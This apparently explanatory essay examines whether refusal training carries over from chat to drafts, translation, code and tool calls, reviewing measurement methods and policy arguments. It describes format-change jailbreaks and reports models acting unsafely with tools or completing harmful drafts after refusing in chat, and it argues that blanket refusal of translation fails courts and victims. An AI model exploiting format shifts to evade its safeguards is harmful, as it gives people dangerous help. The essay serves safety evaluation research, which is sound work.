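# Whether safety training against jailbreaks carries over from chat to co-authoring and other formats

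## Refusal training, interaction formats and how carry-over is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline requests that could help someone do serious harm. Developers teach this last behavior, called refusal, mostly through examples in which a user asks for something and an assistant answers. But a harmful task can also come as a half-written document to finish, a code file, a text to translate, or an instruction to a model connected to software that can send email or move money.

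An interaction format is the way a task is given to a model and its output is used. A model that has learned to refuse in one format does not always refuse in another. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests, first as plain chat and then with software tools attached. The models acted unsafely on 10 to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. Interpreting figures like these requires knowing how models are trained to refuse and what the percentages count.

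### From text predictor to chat assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers break a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with openly published data and recipes, says that the smaller model, with 7 billion adjustable numbers, was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage. A much shorter second stage, midtraining, concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering. For one collection of code, the developers rearranged half of the files so that the model was given the beginning and the end and had to predict the middle, which means it practised completing unfinished files before it became an assistant.

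Developers call the result a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so if the text looks like a conversation in which an assistant speaks next, the model is likely to write an assistant's answer. In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a chat request fills the user's turn of a dialogue, and the model writes the next turn as an "Assistant" character would. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training draws out and refines this character from the many that a model learns to imitate during pretraining. Researchers can already study refusal in a base model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) prompted an Olmo base model using only "User" and "Assistant" as labels, supplied the opening of the reply, and measured how often the model went on to refuse.

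In a finished product, a chat template replaces such improvised labels with fixed markers, usually special tokens that don't occur in ordinary text, to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *Olmo 3* reports that when its developers introduced these markers during midtraining, the model scattered them through its answers. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer read the answers. With the same layout written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The developers therefore separated earlier instruction examples with blank lines and introduced the markers only in the next stage, which also includes tens of thousands of safety examples.

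That stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate complete answers to sample prompts. When the prompt is harmful, the sample answer is a refusal. Safety is a small part of this training. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that reasons before answering learned from about 2.27 million examples, and 89,642 of them (4%) came from three safety collections.

The next stage is preference training, in which the model sees two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model under training produces three answers to each harmful prompt, and a second model labels them. If the three include both a spontaneous refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the chosen answer and the unsafe one the rejected answer. The harmful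 prompts were often one-sentence tasks, so without extra examples the data would have paired short task requests "almost only with refusals". A model could then have learned to react to the format, refusing short requests instead of harmful ones. To prevent this, the training data also included harmless requests with the same sentence frame.

The last stage is usually reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In refusal training of the traditional kind, the grader checks whether the model refused the prompts it should refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe why OpenAI moved away from this for GPT-5. Its earlier model o3 fully answered one wording of a hazardous technical question and refused another, more openly suspicious wording that asked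 for the same information. Their replacement grades the output. Each answer receives a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Output-based safety training gives no reward to an unsafe answer, however useful, but can give a substantial reward to a refusal that explains itself and offers a harmless alternative. One comparison used roughly 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic to test two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with the newer, output-based method gave safer answers when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, and the two were about equally safe on other requests. An output-based reward might well carry over better to drafts and code because it depends less on how the user asked, but the comparison did not vary the format, so it cannot show whether this happens.

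Some current safety training also covers formats other than chat. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning mixture of single questions, longer conversations, jailbreaks and tool-use tasks, with safety held at 5% of the whole. The developers removed tasks that the model already handled reliably after supervised fine-tuning. Such mixtures affect how to interpret any test on a released model, because the model may already have been trained on the format that the test treats as new.

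### Jailbreaks and the formats compared

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) studies prompts that wrap a request in a persona and a scenario. Many jailbreaks disguise the request or use a computer search to find effective wording. A change of format can have the same effect without any disguise. *HarDBench* (Kim, Han and Chang, 2026), a benchmark built from harmful drafts, gives the model undisguised harmful text and an instruction to improve it.

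Five formats recur in this literature. The examples below are all about baking bread, to keep the subject constant while the form changes.

| Format | Harmless example | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | A user asks how to bake a rye loaf | All of the content |
| Transformation task | A user supplies a French bread recipe and asks for it in English | New wording for existing content |
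| Draft completion | A user supplies a recipe with the quantities and the last steps missing and asks for a finished version | The missing content, fitted to the user's text |
| Code file | A programmer opens a recipe program in which the function that scales ingredients is empty | Working code for the gap |
| Tool call | A user asks a model with access to a kitchen timer to time the second rise | An action, here starting the timer |

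A direct request is a task put to the model as a plain chat question or instruction, and it is the baseline for the other formats. Transformation tasks include summarising, proofreading and translation. Draft completion belongs to co-authoring, in which a user supplies a partial text and the model completes, revises or expands it. The instruction that comes with the draft, called the task framing, largely decides which kind of work the model does. With the same draft, a user might ask the model to "correct the spelling", which means reworking the existing text, or to "fill in whatever is missing", which calls for elaboration, or adding substance that the text lacks.

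Interaction format is separate from the chat template. When a user pastes a draft into a chat window, the draft still sits between the template's usual markers and the model still writes in the assistant's turn, so a missing template cannot explain a failure to refuse. A code-completion product, by contrast, may send the model a bare file with no markers.

### Two questions about carry-over

For anyone who wants to deploy a released model, the practical question is whether it refuses harmful requests in a new format. Researchers can test this with little effort by recasting a set of such requests in that format and counting the refusals. In an early example, *SG-Bench*, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) collected 1,442 malicious queries and presented them to 13 models as ordinary requests, as multiple-choice questions and as answers whose safety the model had to judge. Most of the models did worse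 on the multiple-choice and judging tasks than on the ordinary requests, which Mou and colleagues took as a sign that safety training generalises poorly.

A weakness of this inference is that nobody outside the companies knew what the proprietary models had been trained on. If a model completes a harmful draft, its refusal training may not have carried over from chat, or another part of its training may have rewarded it for finishing any draft. If it refuses, the refusal training may have carried over, or the developers may have included harmful drafts in the training examples, as the Beam developers did with tool-use tasks. Either result alone therefore can't show whether refusal training generalised.

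Measuring carry-over requires control over the training. The experimenter adds refusal examples to a model's training in one format only, and measures its behaviour in another format before and after. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) provides a small, clean example of such training. It uses 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with helpful answers. None of these records contains a tool definition, a tool call or a tool's output, and none of the harmful requests appears among the 296 used for evaluation. The models are then tested on tasks with tools, so they cannot have copied any change the extra training causes there from a tool-use example in the added data. Kim and colleagues go further and train copies of the same models on either direct requests or drafts, then test each copy on both.

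Even this design can't isolate the effect of safety training when it starts from a released chat model, because that model has already had safety training whose details are unknown. The experiment then shows only what the added examples change. Relying on a single training run is another weakness, because a different random seed can produce a somewhat different model. *Before Retrieval Begins* used one recipe and one seed for every model. The harmless half of the training set is also essential, because a model that learned to refuse everything would look perfectly safe in every format.

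### Attack success rate

The commonest measure is the attack success rate: the share of harmful test prompts whose output a study's judge marks as harmful. With $n$ prompts $p_i$, outputs $o_i$ and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(o_i, p_i).$$

The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, or more often another language model with written criteria.

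In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing two such rates. The quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Survival rates of 65% on a new drug and 40% on the old one don't show that the new drug is better if the first rate is for two years and the second for three. A larger sample would not fix that comparison. Comparing a chat rate based on one attempt per request with a draft rate based on the best of five attempts has the same defect.

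Elementary probability shows how large this defect can be. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. They also sent Llama 2, a model from 2023, 50 harmful requests 100 times each without any jailbreak. By their stricter judge, half of the requests drew a harmful answer at least once.

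### Conditioned divergence

One way to measure carry-over is to subtract the attack success rate in chat from the rate in the new format. This raw gap measures how much more harmful output the new format yields overall, but not how often a refusal was lost. Gupta and colleagues therefore use conditioned divergence, which takes the requests a model refuses in chat and measures the share on which it acts unsafely in another format.

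Their test requests come in matched sets, each with the same underlying intent, written once as chat and twice for a model with tools. Let $T$ be the collection of harmful sets and $T_R$ the part of it in which the model refused the chat version. For another format $m$, conditioned divergence is

$$\Delta_m = \frac{|\{t \in T_R : \text{the model acts unsafely on } t \text{ in format } m\}|}{|T_R|}.$$

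The denominator matters, as an invented example shows. Two models each receive 100 harmful requests, first in chat and then as drafts. Suppose that each model does something unsafe whenever it does not refuse, and that it fulfils a request as a draft whenever it fulfilled that request in chat.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in chat | 80 | 40 |
| Unsafe in chat | 20 | 60 |
| Unsafe on drafts | 40 | 80 |
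| Raw gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| Refused in chat, unsafe on drafts | 20 | 20 |
| Conditioned divergence | 20/80 = 25% | 20/40 = 50% |

Both models produce 20 more unsafe outputs on drafts than in chat, but model A loses a quarter of its chat refusals and model B loses half. The raw gap of 20 measures how much harm the draft format adds. Refusal carries over better in model A, which keeps a larger share of its refusals.

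The raw gap can also hide losses behind gains. Imagine a model C that refuses 80 requests in chat, like model A, and is unsafe on 40 drafts, like model A. But suppose it now declines 10 of the 20 requests it had fulfilled in chat. Then 30 of its 40 unsafe drafts must come from requests it had refused, and its conditioned divergence is 30/80, or 37.5%, with the raw gap still at 20 points. Under the same simplifying assumption the general relation is

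$$\text{raw gap} = R\,\Delta - (1-R)\,g,$$

where $R$ is the share of requests refused in chat and $g$ is the share of the remaining requests on which the model becomes safe in the new format. The first term counts refusals lost and the second counts refusals gained.

Conditioned divergence has its own bias, caused by chance. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request with probability 90% in every format. The raw gap is then zero on average. But among the requests it refused in chat, it will act unsafely on about 10% in the other format, so conditioned divergence will average 10% even though format has no effect.

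The randomness is considerable in practice. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests received more than one label among "refuse", "partial" and "comply". Two single runs would disagree less often, since 20 tries offer more chances for a deviation. For one Llama model, a single answer agreed with the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time. A conditioned divergence of 50% is far more than this noise could produce. A divergence of 10%, the lowest that Gupta and colleagues found with ordinary prompts, is close enough to the noise that it would help to run the chat version twice as a control and compute the divergence between the two runs.

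### What else changes along with the format

Ideally, the chat version and the new version of a request would differ only in format, but they rarely do. Several of the other differences increase the measured gap.

**Pressure.** A request recast in another format may also be more insistent than the original. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the tone from neutral through deferential to urgent. Without tools, none of the three models acted unsafely. With tools, the unsafe rate depended on the wording and was highest under urgency for all three. One model made no unsafe calls under neutral wording but made some under each of the five alternatives. The urgent wording also told the model to skip procedural checks, so it changed the instructions as well as the tone. Gupta and colleagues test pressure in a separate version of each request. They acknowledge that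 they could not separate the availability of tools from the wording of the request, because their tool prompts name specific tools and their chat prompts do not.

An instruction to add missing quantities to a draft requires precision that a short chat question may not. If the judge's score rises with precision, the draft version will score higher for that reason alone. Kim and colleagues run the drafts with and without their task framing, which separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of the draft. A chat request for the same level of detail would be a useful further control.

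When a user supplies a draft or a text to translate, some of the harmful content in the output comes from the user, whereas in a response to a direct request it all comes from the model. A model that only corrected the commas in a harmful draft could therefore be counted as successfully attacked, even though it gave the user no new harmful content. For this reason, Kim and colleagues also record how often the output is more harmful than the user's draft. Studies that report only the harmfulness of the final text do not separate the model's contribution from the user's.

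Few choices affect measured success rates as much as the choice of judge. Nguyen and colleagues scored responses to requests translated into languages with little training data. A judge that only looked for missing refusal phrases counted 96.0% as successes, while a language model that followed written criteria on how specific and convincing the answer was counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final responses from one of the tested models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, treating translation as the task. Counting such responses as successes is an especially awkward error in a study of formats, because requests for drafts, translations and code files can easily produce outputs with neither a refusal nor usefully harmful content. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* deals with the problem by labelling refusal and harm separately.

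Studies also differ in the threshold they use to count a jailbreak as successful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes when it compares judges, and one of those judges uses a threshold of 0.25 on its scale. Kim and colleagues count an output only if it receives the top score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The same partly harmful answer could therefore count as a success in one study and not in the other, so rates from different studies should not be used to rank formats. Scoring methods can also differ within a study. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a chat reply was a refusal, but fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe. The rules wrongly flagged 1.4 to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model, which is small compared with most of the divergences the study reports.

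A format can only undo a refusal that the model would otherwise give, so *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* keeps only requests that the model refuses in their plain form. Conditioned divergence applies the same rule by counting only refused requests in its denominator. If a model refuses just 5 of 100 requests in chat, those five cases alone can give it a score of 0% or 100%. They are also likely to be the most blatant requests in the set, whereas a stricter model's refusals would include many borderline requests, which are easier to get a model to answer. Models with different refusal rates are therefore tested on partly different requests, and conditioning does not correct for this.

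The opposite problem is that a model may hardly function in the new format. Of the five models Gupta and colleagues tested, one looked the safest because it had the lowest conditioned divergence with ordinary prompts, at 10%. But it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On harmless requests it used its tools 40% of the time, compared with 83% for the largest model tested.

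## When helping with a harmful text is wrong

A model that refuses a request in chat but helps with a text on the same subject has failed only if it should also have refused to help with the text, which is not always the case. For example, one person may want help with a threatening letter they plan to send, while another has received a nearly identical letter and needs it translated for the police. A study that counted both kinds of help as failures to refuse would overstate how badly refusal training carries over.

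OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public document on how its models should behave. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) accepts that the right answer can depend on how a user frames a request. The assistant should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shop owner which common methods to look out for, even though a thief could read the same list. OpenAI treats that risk as misuse by a person, which falls under its usage policies. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

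### Reworking a text and adding to it

Two requests for personal data in the *Model Spec* show why the source of the content matters. In one, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers, and the assistant should produce it. In the other, a user asks for the home addresses and phone numbers of everyone who works at a company, and the assistant should withhold them. Both answers would contain private details, but the first user already has them, while the second would get them from the model.

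An editing task such as correcting mistakes can be either transformation or elaboration. A proofreader who changes "yeest" to "yeast" in a bread recipe gives the baker nothing new, but one who changes the oven temperature from 20 degrees to 200 makes a recipe work that would have failed. OpenAI distinguishes between these two kinds of edit. The assistant may improve the grammar of a harmful text, but it should not supply missing parts, refine dangerous details or correct instructions meant for a harmful activity.

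*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) groups nine editing and writing tasks by whether the answer draws on the user's text, on what the model learned in training, or on both. Translation, polishing and summarising draw mainly on the user's text. Extending a text, explaining it or writing a story from it draws on both. Three other tasks, such as writing posts on the text's topic, draw mostly on the model's own knowledge. The researchers call all nine tasks harmless because the instructions alone break none of OpenAI's usage policies. They use the term in-content harm for the remaining danger, which lies in the material the user supplies.

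By Chu and colleagues' definition, a model fails whether it translates a harmful text or extends it. OpenAI's rule treats only extending the text as a failure, because that adds harmful content.

### New capability and complicity

Helping with a harmful text can be wrong because it lets someone do harm that they could not do before. It can also be wrong because it makes the helper complicit. A person who knowingly corrects the commas in a blackmail note takes part in the blackmail, even if the note would have worked just as well without the corrections.

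The February 12, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats complicity as a reason to refuse, in addition to the capability a response would provide. In one example, a user asks for the volume of a sphere and adds that it is for a bomb they want to build. The assistant should refuse, although the formula is in any school textbook. It also should not disavow the bomb and then calculate the volume anyway. But if a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb without any sign of wanting to build one, the assistant should calculate it. The user would learn the same number in both cases, so that cannot explain the difference. OpenAI's stated reason is that "helping would be an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior".

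The distinction matters for co-authoring because a user who supplies a harmful text often needs very little from the model. If the help adds almost nothing, there may be little reason to worry that it makes the user more capable of harm, but the helper can still be complicit, depending on what the helper knows about the user's purpose.

### OpenAI's rule on supplied text

OpenAI has narrowed its position on transformation tasks since it first published one. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) on May 8, 2024. Under that draft, the assistant was never to refuse to transform or analyse content the user had supplied. Taken literally, this exception covered anything a person could paste into a prompt.

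The February 2025 version replaced this with a duty to comply with "limited requests", whose extent depends on the kind of content. Prohibited content, which includes only sexual content involving minors, may not appear in any output, even a translation or summary of the user's own text. Restricted content includes detailed instructions for dangerous activities and private personal data. Sensitive content includes erotica, extreme gore, and extremist and hateful material. The assistant should normally agree to transform restricted or sensitive content that the user supplies.

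The exception applies only when the text itself is in the prompt, so a user cannot supply a title or a link and have the assistant fetch the rest. A research purpose doesn't entitle anyone to new restricted material. The exception lifts only the bans on restricted and sensitive content, so every other rule still applies, including the one against helping with a crime. It also covers only information, so an assistant with access to software may not carry out a forbidden action on the grounds that it is "translating" the user's text into a command.

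OpenAI argues that if the user already has the content, "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal", especially since ordinary software can already translate, format and check spelling. It also cites many legitimate uses, such as content moderation and data labelling.

The argument that users already have access to the text works well for spelling and formatting. It is weaker for translation, because users may be unable to read the text they have. A user with a manual in an unfamiliar language gains something from an English version, so OpenAI must then rely on the claim that another translation program would have translated it. The argument also doesn't cover other readers. Someone who translates propaganda to publish it already has the text, but the translation's intended readers may not.

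The rule's wording remained stable in the April 11 and October versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 the company renamed its highest level of authority "Root" and placed it above every instruction from a system message, developer or user. The transformation rule has Root authority in the October version, so a company that builds a moderation tool on an OpenAI model cannot widen the exception by telling the model to ignore its limits.

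The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reorganises the guidance around five values, including minimising harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged it philosophically and practically similar to its predecessor. None of the sixteen headings in his review concerns transformation tasks, which is weak evidence that the rule survived without a major change. He does note a new instruction not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

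Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the latest *Model Spec* may have widened the contrast. With a rule like OpenAI's, a tester can compare the output with the supplied text and check whether the model added anything forbidden. A standard of good character requires more judgement about who is asking and why, so two careful testers could disagree about the same proofread letter.

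### Would a human translator refuse?

Chu and colleagues think that a harmless instruction is not enough to justify processing a harmful text. Their argument starts from the conduct of human professionals:

1. Professional translators must refuse some material, even though translation itself is morally neutral.
2. They refuse because of what the text contains, so acting ethically means judging the content as well as the task.
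3. A model that shares human values should judge content in a comparable way.
4. A model that meets harmful material in a harmless task should therefore stop.

To support the claim about translators, Chu and colleagues cite the ethics code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters. They say it requires members to turn down material that could harm the public interest, the law or the profession, and give texts on weapon production as an example. They also cite Tarek Mehanna, whom a US court convicted of providing material support to al-Qaeda. The support included translating radical books and videos into English for a website.

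Both examples show that translating a text can be wrong because of a combination of its content, the translator's purpose and the audience. A translator who turns an extremist leaflet into English so that a court can try its author is serving the public interest and the law, which the code protects. Mehanna translated for a website that spread the material, and translation was only part of the support he gave. Had he translated the same pages for the prosecution, nobody would have called it support for al-Qaeda.

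This weakens the inference from translators to a general rule about content. Courts, historians and moderators need to process texts they did not write and do not endorse. So do victims, who may want a summary of months of abusive messages because they cannot bear to read them again. A model that stopped whenever it found harmful material would fail these people in particular, because the texts they need help with contain it.

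A defender of the argument could reply that a chat model cannot tell a historian from a propagandist, and that professionals could use a specially approved service instead. The first point is largely right. A human translator can ask what a job is for and check the client's name. OpenAI tells its assistant never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, and a model could seldom verify the answer anyway. But this difficulty also weakens the analogy. If the model knows less about the user than the translator knows about the client, the translator's practice of judging each job offers limited guidance, and the developer has to choose a default for everyone who might send the text. Approved services would help institutions much more than they would help a person who has received threats.

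The fact that the user already has the text answers some versions of the argument better than others. A summary of a weapons manual probably gives its owner little new capability, but a translator who knows that the client wants to recruit readers is not excused because the client already had the text. Human professionals usually cannot excuse their part in a wrong by pointing out that somebody else would have taken the job. The availability of other tools weakens the case for refusing, but it also makes a refusal less harmful to legitimate users, who can use those tools too.

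Chu and colleagues and OpenAI also differ over what should happen after the model stops. Chu and colleagues write that a morally conscious person should both stop and report harmful material. OpenAI leaves any reporting to the company. It forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. The company monitors for misuse automatically and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police after a person has reviewed the case.

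The argument therefore shows that a harmless instruction does not make every text acceptable to process, but not that harmful content alone is reason enough to stop. This affects how to interpret the paper's finding that translation drew harmful output for over half of the texts on average across nine models, because that figure includes some outputs that a good translator would also have produced.

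### Judging the output instead of the request

OpenAI uses the term "safe completion" for giving as much help as safety allows, rather than choosing only between answering and refusing. OpenAI used output-based training to teach GPT-5 to do this, and in September 2025 made it the refusal style of the *Model Spec*.

In one example, a user wants an advertisement for a flatmate that excludes white people. The approved answer in the February 2025 version was a one-line refusal, but in the October version the assistant explains that it can't include the racial exclusion and then writes the rest of the advertisement. When editing a harmful draft, a model can similarly work on the harmless parts and state what it has left out, instead of finishing the whole draft or rejecting it.

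Judging only the output leaves open what to compare it with. Suppose a judge gives the user's draft a harm score $H(d)$ and the edited version a score $H(o)$. An absolute standard looks at $H(o)$, while an incremental one looks at the harm the edit has added,

$$a = H(o) - H(d).$$

For example, on a harm scale from 1 to 5, a leaflet that scores 5 would still score 5 after a faithful translation, so the translation would fail the absolute standard even though $a = 0$. An incomplete procedure that scores 3 and rises to 5 when the model fills its gaps would fail both the absolute and incremental standards, with $a = 2$. OpenAI's transformation rule resembles the incremental standard. The reward formula $r = h \cdot s$ is compatible with either, depending on whether the grader allows for user-supplied content when assigning the safety score $s$.

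If the reward has no exception for translation, a faithful translation of a harmful text earns almost nothing, however useful it is, so training would favour a refusal or a milder translation. Milder text is a sensible compromise for most writing tasks. But when the text is evidence in a trial, a milder translation is worse than a refusal, because the court might rely on a version that hides what the defendant wrote. A model that leaves something out of a translation must at least make the omission visible.

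The incremental standard also has gaps. A procedure that lacks only one quantity may already score 4, so supplying that quantity adds only one point even though it makes the text usable. A published translation adds nothing to the score but may reach thousands of new readers. Comparing two texts also can't reveal complicity, because the output looks the same whoever asked for it. OpenAI has kept intent in its standard for this or a similar reason. In a comment on one example, it writes that a hard refusal is appropriate for malicious intent.

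### Five cases

The table applies each view to five requests. For Chu and colleagues, it uses their definition of in-content harm, which does not consider the user's purpose. The last column assumes a grader who sees only the output and uses an absolute standard.

| Request | OpenAI, 2024 draft | OpenAI, 2025 versions | Chu and colleagues | Output graded alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate an extremist leaflet for a court | Translate | Translate | Stop | Unsafe |
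| Proofread a threatening letter for its sender | Proofread | Decline | Stop | Unsafe unless the threat goes |
| Summarise abusive posts for a moderator | Summarise | Summarise | Stop | Safe if factual and restrained |
| Fill the gaps in a dangerous procedure | Exception does not apply | Decline | Stop | Unsafe |
| Continue a crime novel | Exception does not apply | Continue without usable instructions | Depends on the draft | Safe without usable instructions |

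The request for the procedure is the only one that nobody would defend fulfilling. The missing content isn't in the user's text, so an assistant can't justify supplying it on the grounds that the user already has it, and a research purpose makes no difference under the 2025 rule. HarDBench, the benchmark of harmful drafts, tests requests of this kind, so a high attack success rate there is easier to interpret than a high rate on translation. An assistant could still explain why the procedure is dangerous and suggest a safer way to reach any legitimate goal behind the request.

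Refusing to translate the leaflet would be wrong, because a court cannot judge a text it cannot read and the translation adds no propaganda to the original. The same translation would be objectionable if the user had said they planned to distribute it. A test prompt that contains only the leaflet and the word "translate" omits the user's purpose, which determines whether the model should help. In that situation, OpenAI's instruction to assume good intentions favours translating, while Chu and colleagues' definition favours refusing.

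The threatening letter is the hardest case for a rule based on added content. Correcting its grammar adds no new threat, and the 2024 draft would have required the assistant to do it. Under the 2025 versions, the ban on improving a user's plans for illicit behaviour still applies when the user shows that they mean to send the letter. The assistant could offer to help write a firm complaint without threats instead. If the user received the letter and wants a clean copy for the police, the assistant should help without altering the threat.

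Summarising can reduce harm in a way that translation cannot. A moderator needs to know who is being attacked, how and how often, and a factual summary can include this without repeating the slurs. Even the ban on sexual content involving minors allows a non-graphic, factual account of abuse, although the assistant may not reproduce or condense the sexual content itself.

Continuing the novel is all elaboration, and usually there is nothing wrong with it. A murder in a story gives the reader no new means of killing anyone. OpenAI allows even extreme gore where an artistic context makes it appropriate, but its ban on detailed, actionable instructions has no exception for fiction. A character may therefore build a weapon in the next chapter as long as the text doesn't give steps a reader could carry out. If the user's chapter already contains a working procedure, the assistant may correct the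 spelling but should not change the technical details.

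## Translating, summarising and judging harmful text

Many models will carry out an ordinary task, such as translation, on harmful text that a user pastes in. In March 2026 Chu and colleagues published measurements of this behaviour across nine models, nine tasks and 1,357 harmful texts.

### Nine tasks on 1,357 harmful texts

Chu and colleagues obtained the texts from a small model trained to comply with any request. The model wrote questions in ten categories of harm, and the researchers kept 50 per category. It then wrote five versions of its answer to each question. The researchers ran the 2,500 answers through OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that detects content that violates OpenAI's policies, and kept the 1,357 that it flagged. Two people read 400 of these and, after discussing their differences, labelled all 400 harmful.

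The categories cover hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with separate categories for threats, self-harm instructions, stated intent to self-harm and graphic violence. None covers weapons, fraud or hacking, although the paper's main example is translating instructions for a nuclear bomb. The results therefore concern offensive and distressing texts far more than texts that would help someone do something dangerous.

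Each model performed nine tasks on each text, producing 12,213 responses. The researchers again used the Moderation API to label each response, after checking it on 600 responses, where it agreed with human labels about 80% of the time. The table gives the share of texts for which each task produced harmful output, averaged over the nine models.

| Task | Main source of the content | Harmful output |
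|---|---|---|
| Translate into traditional Chinese | User's text | 51.2% |
| Summarise in bullet points | User's text | 40.0% |
| Polish | User's text | 31.9% |
| Explain with examples | Both | 35.2% |
| Write a story based on the text | Both | 32.5% |
| Complete and extend | Both | 26.8% |
| Suggest ways to spread the text's ideas | Model's knowledge | 14.5% |
| Write posts in the same tone about an invented ethnic group | Model's knowledge | 9.5% |
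| Write posts on the same topic about that group | Model's knowledge | 7.1% |

The average is 41% for the three tasks that draw mainly on the user's text, 10% for those that draw mostly on the model's own knowledge, and about 32% for those that draw on both. Chu and colleagues conclude that tasks relying on supplied content are more susceptible. The method partly explains this pattern, because the same classifier chose the texts and judged the outputs. It will usually label a faithful translation "harmful", whereas a model that writes something new from the same text has many ways to avoid that label.

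A smaller experiment tested more directly whether the source of the material matters. Six models wrote posts about a fictional character from 94 hateful texts, using either the text alone or the text and their own knowledge. Human annotators labelled the posts. Restricting GPT-4 Turbo to the text raised its harmful rate by 32 percentage points, and three other models showed increases of 9 to 23 points. The other two, both Llama models, produced nothing harmful either way. Chu and colleagues infer that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than material from a user. But a model restricted to a hateful text has little else to write from, so its harmful rate could rise even if it filtered both sources equally.

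In an exception to the general pattern, Gemini 3 Pro wrote harmful posts about the invented ethnic group for 41% of the texts when asked to match their tone. These posts averaged only 1.8 on a 1-to-5 scale of how closely a response follows the supplied text, so most of their content was Gemini's own. The next highest rate on this task was 24%, for Vicuna, a small open model from 2023.

Results varied more between models than between tasks. The following figures are the average number of harmful outputs per text, out of a possible nine.

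| Model | Harmful outputs per text |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.04 |
| Qwen3 | 3.94 |
| Vicuna | 3.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.91 |
| Gemma | 1.06 |
| Llama 2 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 |

The number of harmful outputs also varied with the kind of harm in the text. Texts with graphic violence led to 4.8 harmful outputs on average, and hateful texts led to 0.9. GPT-5.2 had one of the widest ranges, with 7.3 for violence and 1.4 for hate.

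In another test on the 94 hateful texts, Chu and colleagues instructed six models to check the material for harmful content before translating it. The harmful rate fell below 5% for five models and from 100% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers take this to mean that models can tell harmful content from harmless content but do not always use the ability. This is plausible and would explain how a model can refuse a question in chat and then translate an answer to it. But the instruction also implies that the user would welcome a refusal, so part of the drop may come from the models acting on that hint.

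### Which of the harmful outputs are failures

Under OpenAI's transformation rule, an assistant should normally translate or summarise hateful, sexual or violent material that the user supplies. About half of the harmful outputs that Chu and colleagues counted came from translating, summarising or polishing text. Most of these would be correct behaviour under the rule as long as the user had shown no harmful purpose, and the test prompts gave no purpose.

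Within that half, polishing requests and texts about self-harm need separate treatment. Polishing can go beyond grammar and make a threat or a piece of propaganda more effective, which the rule does not excuse. Of the 1,357 texts, 580 are about self-harm. If a text describes the writer's plan to hurt themselves, that writer may be the user, and a model that only translated it would then be ignoring a person in danger.

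The other half of the harmful outputs comes from tasks that call for at least some elaboration. An explanation of a hateful text can be useful to a teacher or a moderator, and a violent story may be harmless fiction. Extending a harassing text or suggesting how to spread it is much harder to defend, because the model supplies harmful material or practical help that the user did not have. The average rates of 27% and 15% on those two tasks are therefore better evidence of a safety failure than the 51% on translation.

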